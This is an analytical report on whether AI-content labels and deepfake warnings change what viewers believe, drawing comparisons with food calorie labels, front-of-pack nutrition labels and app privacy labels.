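A question with a right answer is better, but it has to be unambiguous. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) asked viewers of a faked confession, "Do you think the video shows what actually happened?" Some answered that the video showed a man describing a bribe, not the bribe itself. Others, who had seen a version with background noise over the key words, commented on the noise. The researchers discarded the results. "Did this man say these words on camera?" would probably have been less ambiguous.

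### Sensitivity and bias

Even with good questions, a count of right answers can mislead. If a warning makes people call every picture fake, they will catch all the fakes without being any better at telling fake pictures from real ones. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart (sensitivity) from the tendency to favour one answer (bias).

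Researchers start with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of AI images that people correctly call AI. The false alarm rate, FA, is the share of genuine photographs that they wrongly call AI. The formulas are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

bias: c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the normal (bell) curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell the items apart. A positive c means they are reluctant to say "AI", and a negative c means they say it readily.

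Suppose that people judge 100 AI images and 100 photographs under three conditions, with these made-up results:

| Condition | AI images called AI | Photographs called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A general warning that fakes exist | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Accurate labels on most AI images | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |

The general warning raises the number of fakes caught from 50 to 69, but people also mistake almost twice as many genuine photographs for fakes. d′ stays the same, so the warning has only made them more suspicious. The labels double d′ because they identify which images to suspect.

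An experiment needs to show people both real and fake items, because with only fakes, greater suspicion and better judgement produce the same result. People also need help identifying fakes. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British test in which 21.6% of participants picked out the deepfake from five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

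### What the words convey

In an early study of label wording in 2023, Epstein and colleagues tested nine terms on thousands of people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. According to Lockhart and Tessono's summary, people consistently connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content. People took "AI-generated" and "generated with an AI tool" to describe how something was made, and these terms did not prompt them to consider whether it was true.

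A company that wants people to know where a picture came from has good reason to label it "AI-generated" rather than use a phrase such as YouTube's "altered or synthetic content".

Gamage and colleagues (2025) compared ten label designs that varied in tone, colour and icons, position, and level of detail. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that every design in that study led participants to believe the content was AI-generated or edited. The design affected how much participants trusted the label but not whether they said they would engage with the post.

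*It Works When It Works* reports a similar result from two online experiments with political images. Labels clearly reduced how much people thought a human had contributed to making an image, even when the image was not AI-generated, so viewers evidently believed the labels. The labels did not affect whether people thought the image was truthful or whether they intended to engage with it.

Most people who read a short, plain label seem to understand that AI was involved, but they believe a false label just as readily as a true one.

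### Belief in true and false claims

Several larger experiments did find that labels change what people believe. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. After an unrelated, distracting task, participants rated how strongly they believed the post's main claim.

The researchers reported effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's ratings vary. In the first of their two experiments, with 3,223 people, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 SD. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw this label was more convinced than about 44 of every 100 people who saw no label, instead of 50. A "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 SD and a "false" label by 0.23 SD.

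The second experiment, with 4,356 people, combined a warning that the image could mislead with information about how it was made. Together, the warning and the words "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief by 0.34 SD, which was if anything slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

All of these posts were both AI-made and misleading, so the experiments can't show whether people had become better at judging claims or had just learned to distrust anything with a label.

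Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed their survey to find out. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU the same 24 news-style posts, six of each of four kinds:

- a human-made image with a true claim, such as a report that officials had tried to save ballots from an arson attack
- a human-made image with a false claim, such as the discovery of an unknown species at Chernobyl
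- an AI image with a true claim, such as Lady Gaga's appearance in a television series
- an AI image with a false claim, such as a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham

One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and the last saw labels with deliberate errors on a third of the posts. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims illustrated by AI images. People correctly rejected such a claim 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated by AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated by ordinary photographs. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

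Overall, people shown labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Counting belief in a true claim as a hit, d′ was 0.41 in the groups with labels and 0.47 in the group without. For an unbiased person, that is the difference between getting about 58% and about 59% correct. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), so the labels may have made no difference to overall accuracy. Labels didn't change people's bias. All the groups leaned towards disbelief, with an average c of 0.47.

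*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, found that labels on AI images reduced belief in the accompanying political news even when the news was true. The experimental setup made such side effects fairly easy to produce. Participants who saw labels had read that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated, and their task was to identify false claims. The researchers also had to write the true captions for the AI images themselves, because they couldn't find enough real examples.

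### What a missing label implies

A viewer who learns what labels mean will naturally draw conclusions from posts that have none. How far this is justified depends on coverage.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 250 are AI-made, a third of those carry a label, and no genuine post does. The 25% share is close to the share of AI imagery that AI Forensics found in TikTok search results in 2025, and a third is the labelling rate that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes from risk-related searches. About 83 posts are therefore labelled. The other 917 consist of 750 genuine posts and 167 AI-made ones, so 18% of the unlabelled posts are AI-made.

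Someone who assumes that unlabelled posts are real is wrong about those 167 posts, and would make about nine mistakes in a session of 50 unlabelled posts. A missing label lowers the chance that a post is AI-made only slightly, from 25% to 18%. If 90% of the AI posts were labelled, only 25 of 775 unlabelled posts (3%) would be AI-made, and the assumption would work fairly well.

The share of unlabeled posts that are AI-made is p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr), where p is the share of all posts that are AI-made and r is the share of those that have a label. This is an average. People who want to deceive avoid labels, so an unlabeled shocking video from an unknown account is probably more likely to be AI-made than the average suggests.

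Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether people treat the absence of an AI label as a sign that an image is real. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered images and half with genuine news photographs. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

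Both labels lowered ratings of labelled images by about 0.09 (0.27 to 0.28 SD). The two wordings may have had similar effects because the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned artificial intelligence. Seeing labels raised ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

The increase could be harmful for unlabelled AI images, but more trust is justified for genuine photographs. Ratings rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The second increase could not be distinguished from zero, and the study was too small to establish that the two increases differ.

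A rough worst-case calculation assumes that unlabelled AI images gain the full 0.019. In the example of 1,000 posts, labels would remove 83 × 0.091, or 7.6 points, of misplaced trust from labelled AI posts and add 167 × 0.019, or 3.2 points, to unlabelled ones, so they would still do more good than harm. The two effects would cancel out if labels covered about 17% of the AI posts. Below that level, people would on balance trust AI posts more than they would without labels. This assumes that the effect on unlabelled posts stays the same at every level of coverage, which nobody has shown, and people might stop relying on labels they rarely see.

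Other experiments differ on the size of this effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The second experiment in *It Works When It Works* found a total effect near zero. The paper attributes this to labels implying that unlabelled images were genuine while also making people more sceptical of images in general. If so, either effect could easily be the stronger one on a real platform.

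### Deepfakes that persuade people who know they are fake

Clark and Lewandowsky tested very noticeable warnings in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They made videos in which an invented local official called John Carter confessed to taking a bribe and an invented vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer confessed to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video".

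Participants rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second experiment, the average ratings were:

| What people saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| A real video with noise over the confession | −0.29 |
| The deepfake with no warning | 2.14 |
| The deepfake after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| The deepfake after a warning about this video | 0.62 |

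The deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points when shown without a warning. The specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or about 63%.

Some viewers didn't believe the warning. Between 60% and 82% of those who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and most of them cited visual flaws, not the warning, as a reason. But the video also influenced people who accepted that it was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people (54%) still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. Only 12% of those who watched the obscured video thought him guilty because of what they saw.

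The general warning, by contrast, didn't make people more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, but it greatly reduced the guilt rating. It also reduced the rating among people who watched a genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Signal detection is designed to expose this kind of broad suspicion.

Because Carter is fictional and participants had heard of him only through this video, those who were still swayed may have reasonably inferred that he was meant to be guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the framing of the task could account for some of the video's influence. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

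Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two larger experiments, with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a local politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video's content was "likely to be false" reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had only read about the accident did. Even a warning combined with a voiceover that described the witness as a convicted fraudster removed only about half of the deepfake's effect. The researchers suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the story because it doesn't say who *was* driving, and that people fill the gap with the only answer they have.

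Exposing a deepfake may not fully undo its harm to a real politician. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a candidate's reputation.

### Labels on written arguments

Labels seem to affect the persuasiveness of text even less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans surveyed read messages about one of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms (as listed in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*). The study's 2025 preprint reports that the messages were about equally persuasive whether the label attributed them to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody.

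This result is weaker evidence against labels than it may seem. A good argument for importing medicines is equally good whoever wrote it, so a reader who notices that AI wrote the message, considers the argument and agrees with it has made no mistake. This differs from a faked confession, which is worthless as evidence once the viewer knows it is fake. The word "expert" in the AI label may also have reassured people.

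The results differ when people judge accuracy instead of arguments. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made content seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes a study in which labels could make misinformation seem more credible and correct scientific information seem less so. Some readers may regard AI as an authority on science, which would mean they misunderstand the label.

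### Sharing and other engagement

The evidence on sharing is mixed. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, labels reduced people's stated willingness to share by 0.11 to 0.15 SD across all label types combined, but labels that said only that AI had generated the content had little effect. Gamage's team and *It Works When It Works* found no effect on engagement. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that people became less willing to share labelled posts, including true ones.

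Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies, including *Made with AI* (2026), by Carney, Riveros and Tully, as reporting that engagement can fall when content has an AI label. They warn that this could discourage creators from disclosing. An example in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) supports this concern. A creator who had only used AI to extend a magazine image to fit the layout told LeeYouk that viewers might scroll past a labelled post because they would assume that AI had made all of it.

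A fall in engagement can therefore be good or bad. It protects people if the post shows a fake explosion, but it also penalises creators who disclose their use of AI. If they respond by hiding it, fewer AI posts are labelled and a missing label becomes even less informative.

### Whether a label has to change beliefs

These results have led to a dispute about what AI labels are for. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish two possible goals, which are to tell people how content was made and to protect them from misleading content. A label may succeed at the first without changing what people believe or share, but it fails at the second if their beliefs don't change.

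*It Works When It Works* shows the difference most clearly. Its labels changed what people thought about an image's origin but not how truthful they thought it was. This result is close to ideal if labels are meant to inform people about origin, but disappointing if they are meant to protect people from political fakes.

The public seems to want labels both to show where images come from and to protect people from misinformation. Most of the 18 people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups wanted labels on all AI images, including harmless ones, which suggests an interest in origin for its own sake. But many also expected labels to expose misinformation, and some hoped they would protect elderly relatives. In the survey, 76% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. The labels' small effect on false claims is much less protection than these people were hoping for.

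Changes in belief are a poor test of compliance, though. An AI label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, so people who stop believing a true story because of a label have misunderstood the label. A study that counted every fall in belief as a success would include these misunderstandings. The disclosure duties in Article 50 also concern the origin of content. It is fair to hold a company responsible for whether people learned that a video was synthetic, but not for everything they concluded from it.

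Clark and Lewandowsky's findings are the hardest to reconcile with this position. If half of the people who call a confession fake still rely on it, knowing its origin can't be enough to protect them. But they may have only partly understood the label. Researchers could find out by asking, "Did John Carter say these words?" People who answer no and still think him guilty have understood the label and been swayed anyway, which is a reason to remove harmful deepfakes instead of just labelling them. A better label might help those who answer yes, because they haven't understood the current one.

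### From a survey to a real feed

Nearly all of these experiments made people look at the label. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning came before the video, and Spearing and colleagues' warning stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds. Höltervennhoff and colleagues delayed their questions so that participants would look at the post first. Someone scrolling through a feed may spend only a few seconds on each post and has no reason to look for a label. Spearing and colleagues caution that warnings might therefore work less well in practice than in their study.

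The findings on wording should carry over best from surveys to feeds, since a person who does read "AI-generated" on a phone will probably take it to mean the same thing. The effects on belief are likely to be smaller in a feed. The effects of unlabelled posts are harder to predict, because regular users see thousands of them and may either learn how patchy the labels are or stop noticing labels.

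The Dais experiment came closest to real scrolling. Its 2,472 participants, all Canadian residents aged 16 or over, were told to behave as usual while looking through a reconstruction of their own feed on a desktop computer. With no label, 46% remembered one of the two AI posts and 67% remembered the other. The full-screen warning reduced these figures to 39% and 43%, while the small disclaimer made no significant difference. Among people who remembered a post, neither label significantly changed how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it.

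Lockhart and Tessono's data are too limited to support their conclusion that the small disclaimer is functionally no different from having no label. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 820 people, of whom about 380 remembered the first post. A comparison of two groups of 380 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2 SD. The "AI-generated" label in Wittenberg's first experiment had an effect of 0.14 SD on people who could hardly avoid seeing it, so the Dais experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

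Inattention makes a label's effect much harder to detect. If only 40% of people notice a label, and it lowers belief by 0.14 SD among those who do, the average effect on everyone is about 0.06 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 5,000 people in each group, compared with about 800 if everyone noticed the label. Researchers could learn more from a smaller sample by asking people, after they finish scrolling, which posts had a label and what they learned from it.

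## Studies of nutrition labels

Most experiments on AI labels measure only survey answers, and no AI-label rule has been in force long enough for researchers to measure its effects over several years. Food labels have a much longer record. The law fixes their format, laboratories can check their accuracy, and researchers have measured their effects at every stage from comprehension to purchases.

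### Claimed use and tested understanding

Packaged foods in the United States have carried a standard Nutrition Facts panel since the 1990s. The share of people who say they use it depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Food labeling front of package nutrition information* (2025), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposal for an additional label, reports that 87% of consumers say they have looked at the panel and nearly 80% say they use it sometimes or often. A University of Pennsylvania summary of an FDA survey of 4,398 people reports that only 20% said they consistently used the panel when buying a food for the first time. One in eight people in that survey said they never looked at it, which is consistent with the 87% who said they had, so all three figures may come from the same survey.

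These answers don't show whether people understood what they read. According to the same summary, nearly half of American adults with a college degree misinterpret at least one part of the panel.

Many countries have added a simpler label to the front of the pack. *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) tested whether 12,015 people in 12 countries understood such labels. Participants first ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, using packages with no nutrition information. They then ranked the same products with one of five labels, chosen at random, on every package. An answer counted as correct only if all three products were in the right order.

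| Label | What it shows | Rise in correct rankings: pizzas | Cakes | Cereals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One overall grade, from A in green to E in red | 47% | 229% | 95% |
| Multiple Traffic Lights | Red, amber or green for each nutrient | 30% | 143% | 50% |
| Health Star Rating | One overall rating in stars | 19% | 87% | 46% |
| Warning symbol | A warning for each nutrient above a limit | 13% | 92% | 40% |
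| Reference Intakes | Grams and percentages, with no judgement | 12% | 17% | 27% |

Nobody repeated the task without a label, so practice may explain part of each increase. Practice doesn't affect the comparison between labels, but the choice of task might, because Nutri-Score gives the overall grade people need to rank products overall, while a warning symbol doesn't help them rank two products that are both below the limits. One of the researchers, Serge Hercberg, also led the development of Nutri-Score. Still, the very poor result for Reference Intakes is hard to dismiss, because that label contained information about every product and people made little use of it.

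The study also separates noticing from understanding. At the end, 62% of participants remembered seeing their label, but only 48% of those shown the warning symbol did. Among people who remembered their label, the warning symbol ranked second instead of fourth. It seems to have done badly mainly because people overlooked it, although those who remembered a small black symbol may also have been unusually careful readers.

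The same 12,015 people also rated the labels for qualities such as trust and ease of understanding. Talati, Egnell and colleagues (2019) report in *Consumers’ Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* that traffic lights got the most favourable ratings. A different label had helped people most in the ranking task, so a government that chose a label based on these ratings would not have chosen the most helpful one in that task.

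### The American front-of-pack proposal

The FDA found a similar split when it tested designs for its own label. Its *Quantitative Research on Front of Package Labeling on Packaged Foods* (2024) describes an online experiment with 9,200 people and eight designs of three main types. One type gave only amounts and percentages, much like the food industry's voluntary label. Another listed only the nutrients a product was high in. The third was a box that rated saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high.

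In one task, participants compared three versions of a label and picked the healthiest and least healthy. In the other, they looked at a label on a mock package of cereal, soup or a frozen meal and judged the level of each nutrient. Participants reacted well to the labels that gave only amounts and percentages, but were less likely to judge nutrient levels correctly when using them. The "High In" labels did worst in the comparison task, and the low-medium-high box did best overall. In January 2025 the FDA proposed making a black-and-white version of the box, with percentages, mandatory on most packaged foods.

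Lemmon, Grummon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of front-of-package nutrient labels designed for mandatory implementation in the USA*, criticise that FDA experiment for asking people to compare "nutrient profiles" without defining the phrase. It also never tested foods that are high in one nutrient and low in another, which make up about 40% of the packaged foods Americans buy. In their own trial of 13,929 adults, they used real products and explained each label before testing it.

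All four designs in the trial improved understanding compared with no label. Comprehension was highest with a variant of the FDA's box that dropped the percentages and printed "High" in red. It raised the share of correct answers about the healthiest product by 5.4 percentage points over the FDA's version. But a separate black warning for each excessive nutrient had the largest effect on choices. Participants who saw these warnings chose an unhealthy snack for themselves 5 to 8 percentage points less often than those who saw the other designs. Some participants would receive the snack they chose.

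The FDA's box would rate a sugary drink "Low" for saturated fat, "Low" for sodium and "High" for added sugars. All three ratings are true, but the two "Low" ratings may leave a shopper with too good an impression of the drink. Participants did rate products of this kind as healthier when they saw either version of the box than when they saw the separate warnings.

In an Elsevier press release on a related study, Grummon mentions earlier research in which labels like the FDA's helped people identify healthier products but did not lead them to choose healthier groceries. Comprehension tests and purchase data are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

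The FDA aimed to finalize its proposed front-of-pack nutrition label rule in spring 2026 (Food Engineering, *FDA Could Finalize Front-of-Pack Nutrition Label Rule in Spring 2026*, 2025), but the rule was still under review in June 2026 (Abern, *Food Labeling Reform Is Back*).

### England's calorie labels, from the menu to the meal

Since April 2022, restaurants, cafés, pubs and takeaways in England with 250 or more employees have had to show calories wherever customers choose their food, and to state that adults need around 2,000 kilocalories (kcal) a day. Several research teams measured the results at different stages, so the English rule provides the closest available test of whether compliance with a disclosure rule predicts its effect.

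*Point-of-choice kilocalorie labelling practices in large, out-of-home food businesses* (Polden, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports on visits to 117 outlets in 2021 and return visits to 114 of them in late 2022. The share with any calorie label rose from 21% to 80%. Only 17 outlets (15%) are reported to have met all the criteria, but just seven (6%) met the criterion that calories be as prominent as the dish's name or price. The count of 17 must either leave out that criterion or contain a mistake.

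Among the 24 outlets that had shown calories voluntarily before the law, the average score rose from 4.8 to 5.9 out of nine, a change small enough to be due to chance. The law evidently led many businesses to add labels, but there is little evidence that it improved existing ones.

Three years later, Huse and Kalbus (2026), in *Compliance With England's Calorie Labeling Regulations 3 Years After Policy Implementation*, checked the websites of 77 large chains. All 77 had calorie information somewhere, so an auditor who checked only for that would have passed every chain. But only 40 showed it on the menu that a visitor would see first. On the other sites, customers had to click on a dish, download a separate menu, choose a branch or start an order. Fifteen of the 77 (about 20%) met every criterion.

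Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,578 people outside about 330 outlets before and after the law to see how customers responded to the labels (*Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*). Together, the survey and the outlet visits cover most of the steps between displaying a label and a customer's purchase.

| Stage | Before, 2021 | After, 2022 |
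|---|---|---|
| Outlets with any calorie label | 21% | 80% |
| Customers who said they noticed calorie labels | 16.5% | 31.8% |
| Customers who said they used them to choose | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Average amount by which customers underestimated their meal | 247 kcal | 217 kcal |
| Average calories bought | 1,007 kcal | 1,081 kcal |

After adjusting for differences between the two groups of customers, such as age and type of outlet, the researchers found no significant change in calories bought. The estimate was a rise of 11 kcal (95% confidence interval −27 to +50). However, customers underestimated the calories in their meals by somewhat less than before. This was the only sign of better knowledge, and it is the only measure in the table that resembles objective understanding.

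Customers' reports of noticing labels are not very reliable. In 2021 the share of customers who reported seeing calorie labels was almost as large as the share of outlets that displayed them. Nearly everyone may have noticed the early voluntary labels, or some people may have remembered labels that weren't there. The customer and outlet surveys also covered different sets of outlets, so the labels may have been more common where researchers interviewed customers.

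A survey with a comparison group suggests that the law had a smaller effect on how many people noticed nutrition information. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared annual surveys of people in England with surveys in places without such a law, including Mexico and most of Canada. The share in England who noticed nutrition information on their last restaurant visit rose from 19.7% in 2021 to 25.8% in 2022, 4.8 percentage points more than the change elsewhere. Some respondents' last visit may have been to a small restaurant that the law exempts, in which case the survey would understate noticing at large chains.

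The largest study of purchases also found no clear change. Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling*, used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people. They compared England with Scotland and Wales, leaving out the large chains there because many had adopted the labels voluntarily. They estimated an immediate fall of 96 kcal per person per week, or about 4%, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 20% to a rise of 12%.

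### Whether compliance predicted the effect

Despite these results, calorie labels may still affect the people who read them. The share of customers who used the labels rose by about four percentage points. If each of those extra users had chosen a meal with 200 fewer calories, the average for all customers would have fallen by only 8 kcal, far too little for the exit surveys to detect. *Calorie labelling regulations in England* (Kalbus and Rinaldi, 2025) reports that a recent meta-analysis, which pools many studies, put the effect of calorie labels on choices at 11 kcal per meal. Neither English purchase study can rule out an effect of that size.

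A regulator that published only the display rate would nonetheless have given a very misleading picture of what the law achieved. That rate rose by 59 percentage points, while noticing rose by 15 and use by four.

It is less clear that full compliance would have produced a larger effect. The researchers suggest that weak compliance may explain the disappointing results. This is plausible because customers can't use a label they don't see. Polden and colleagues point to the United States, where one study found calorie labels at 94% of large chains and another found that about 60% of people noticed them. However, those figures come from different surveys with different methods, and differences between the two countries could also explain the gap. Many customers also ignore the labels they see. In the English exit surveys, 78% of those who noticed calorie information after the law took effect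 said they hadn't used it.

A better test would compare customers at well-labelled and badly labelled outlets within England. The same team inspected the labels at some of the outlets where it interviewed customers, so it has at least some of the data needed, but its main analysis did not include label quality. The English evidence so far shows that a high rate of minimal compliance can have little effect, but not how much better a prominent label on every menu would have worked.

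The compliance checks also left out accuracy. Finlay, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector*, bought dishes from 60 outlets in 2024 and had a laboratory burn samples to measure their energy. Official guidance allows calorie labels to be wrong by up to 20%, but 35% of the 236 dishes in the main analysis were outside that margin. Menus overstated the calories about twice as often as they understated them. Under the guidance, enforcement officers should check that labels are present and that businesses use a suitable method to calculate them, but they need not test the food, so a restaurant could pass an inspection even if every calorie label on its menu were wrong.

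### When the label changes the product

A restaurant that has to print "1,400 kcal" beside a burger may prefer to sell a smaller one. If it does, even customers who never read the calorie counts will eat less. Food researchers use the term "reformulation" for changes to existing recipes, and they study it separately from changes in what consumers choose.

*Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the online menus of 78 chains in England in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item fell by 9 kcal, or 2%. Dishes that stayed on the menu had almost the same calories as before, so there was little sign of reformulation. Instead, the chains had dropped items that averaged 458 kcal and added ones that averaged 434. The average fell by 52 kcal in pubs but rose by 42 in fast-food outlets. The study had no comparison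 group and weighted all items equally, regardless of how often people ordered them, so the effect on what people ate could be larger or smaller.

Kalbus and Rinaldi argue that changing menus may be more effective and fairer than providing information. A customer has to notice, understand and act on a label to benefit from it, while a lighter dish requires almost no effort from anyone.

Chile provides stronger evidence that producers respond. Since June 2016 it has required a black octagon on packaged foods that exceed set limits for sugar, saturated fat, sodium or calories. Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of products above at least one of the initial limits fell from 51% before the law to 44% in early 2017. Taillie and colleagues (2021) found that households bought 3.5% fewer calories and 10.2% less sugar after the law than expected from earlier trends. Those falls reflect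 both different food choices and changed recipes. They can't be attributed to the octagons alone, because Chile restricted advertising to children and sales in schools at the same time.

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023), a study of breakfast cereals, helps to separate the two responses. Shoppers switched from labelled to unlabelled cereals, mostly by abandoning products they had wrongly believed to be healthy. This is good evidence that the labels informed people, because a warning that only frightened them should also have driven them away from cereals they already knew were sugary. Many companies changed their recipes, and the new products clustered just below the legal limits. The companies were plainly designing food to avoid the octagon, much like the firms that McBarnet and Whelan studied, but the new recipes also contained less sugar.

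*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies of food labels from 11 countries. Labels reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6% and total fat intake by 10.6%, and increased their vegetable consumption by 13.5%. They also led producers to reduce the sodium in their products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%. The largest effect, on trans fat, rests on only three studies, and manufacturers were also facing bad publicity about trans fat. Once a bakery changed its oil, even shoppers who had never heard of trans fat would have eaten less of it.

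The FDA expects a similar response to its own proposal. It states that reformulation is neither a requirement nor a goal of the rule, but it estimates that the rule would cost industry $333 million a year, including $227 million for changing recipes.

### What producers' responses mean for compliance in spirit

A food label meant to improve health can succeed even if nobody reads it, because the producer may change the recipe in response. AI disclosure rules are meant to inform people, but they can succeed in a similar way if a producer's response makes people's existing beliefs true. Suppose the insurance company with the flood advertisement doesn't want an "AI-generated" label on it and uses footage of a real flood instead. Viewers who assume that a camera recorded the scene are then right without needing a label.

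The company could instead keep the synthetic flood and hide its origin. Either way, the number of labelled videos falls by one. An auditor can't tell from a count of labels whether viewers are correctly informed or deceived, and would also have to estimate how much unlabelled AI content remains.

Like the Chilean cereal makers, a company might also alter its content until it falls just outside the definition. Avoiding a label this way does more good when the limit applies to the harmful ingredient itself. A cereal changed to fall just below the sugar limit contains less sugar than before, but an advertiser who makes a synthetic flood scene just stylised enough not to count as a deepfake may mislead almost as many people.

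Producers also respond only if they expect somebody to read the label, but that reader need not be a shopper. A journalist or a rival company can embarrass a producer with a figure that most customers ignore. A label can put this pressure on companies only if its contents are true and someone can check them.

### Privacy labels in app stores

App stores use privacy labels modelled on food labels, but without the means used to check food labels. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a standard form about the data their apps collect, and it displays the answers as a "privacy nutrition label" on the app's page. Google introduced a similar section in 2022. Both stores rely on developers to report this information themselves.

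Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) audited Apple's privacy labels in *Goodbye Tracking?*, a study of 1,759 iPhone apps. About 22% of the apps with a label claimed to collect no data. Around 80% of those contained software made by a tracking company, and 69% contacted a known tracking domain when first opened. Some of these labels may have been accurate, because an app can contain tracking software without using it, and contacting a tracking domain doesn't prove that the app collected data as Apple defines it. Even so, a "no data collected" label was weak evidence that an app didn't track its users.

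People also had trouble understanding the labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found that unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure led to misunderstandings. Some of the difficulty arose because the labels weren't connected to the phone's privacy settings, where users could have acted on the information. Interviews with 24 people can't establish how common these problems are.

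A clearer design would make a label easier to understand but not more accurate. As with cookie banners, a false statement misleads more people when they can easily understand it. Many AI labels depend on declarations from the people who post the content, and in this way they are more like app privacy labels than calorie counts.

### Where the comparison with food breaks down

The calorie is an agreed unit, so two laboratories that test the same pie should get nearly the same answer, and a regulator can decide how large an error to allow. The label "made with AI" has no such unit, and it covers everything from a slightly retouched photograph to an entirely synthetic film.

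A label giving the percentage of the picture that AI has changed can mislead viewers about which video is more deceptive. Suppose the insurer makes two more versions of its advertisement. In one, AI sharpens genuine footage of a flood and alters every pixel slightly. In the other, AI adds water to genuine footage of a dry street and alters 40% of the pixels. The first version would get the higher percentage, even though only the second shows a flood that never happened.

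Comprehension is also harder to test without a unit. Egnell's team could mark a ranking right or wrong because it had a nutritional score for every product. With AI content, researchers can mark answers to narrow questions such as "Did a camera record this flood?", but they have no agreed answer to "How much of this is AI?"

Checking whether an AI label is accurate is also harder. Finlay and colleagues could order a dish, burn a sample to measure its energy content, and compare the result with the figure on the menu, all without the restaurant's help. No equivalent test exists for a stranger's video that has lost its provenance signals.

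## Standards based on measured understanding

The rules on calorie labels, cookie banners and AI labels specify what a company must show people. A regulator could instead specify what people must know after dealing with the company, and let the company decide how to tell them. The legal scholar Lauren Willis set out a detailed version of this idea in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015).

### Willis's proposal

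Willis takes the model from pollution law. A government can require factories to fit a particular filter, or it can limit what comes out of the smokestack and let each factory find the cheapest way to comply. Disclosure rules resemble the filter requirement. Willis would instead measure the outcome, which in consumer law is the customer's understanding.

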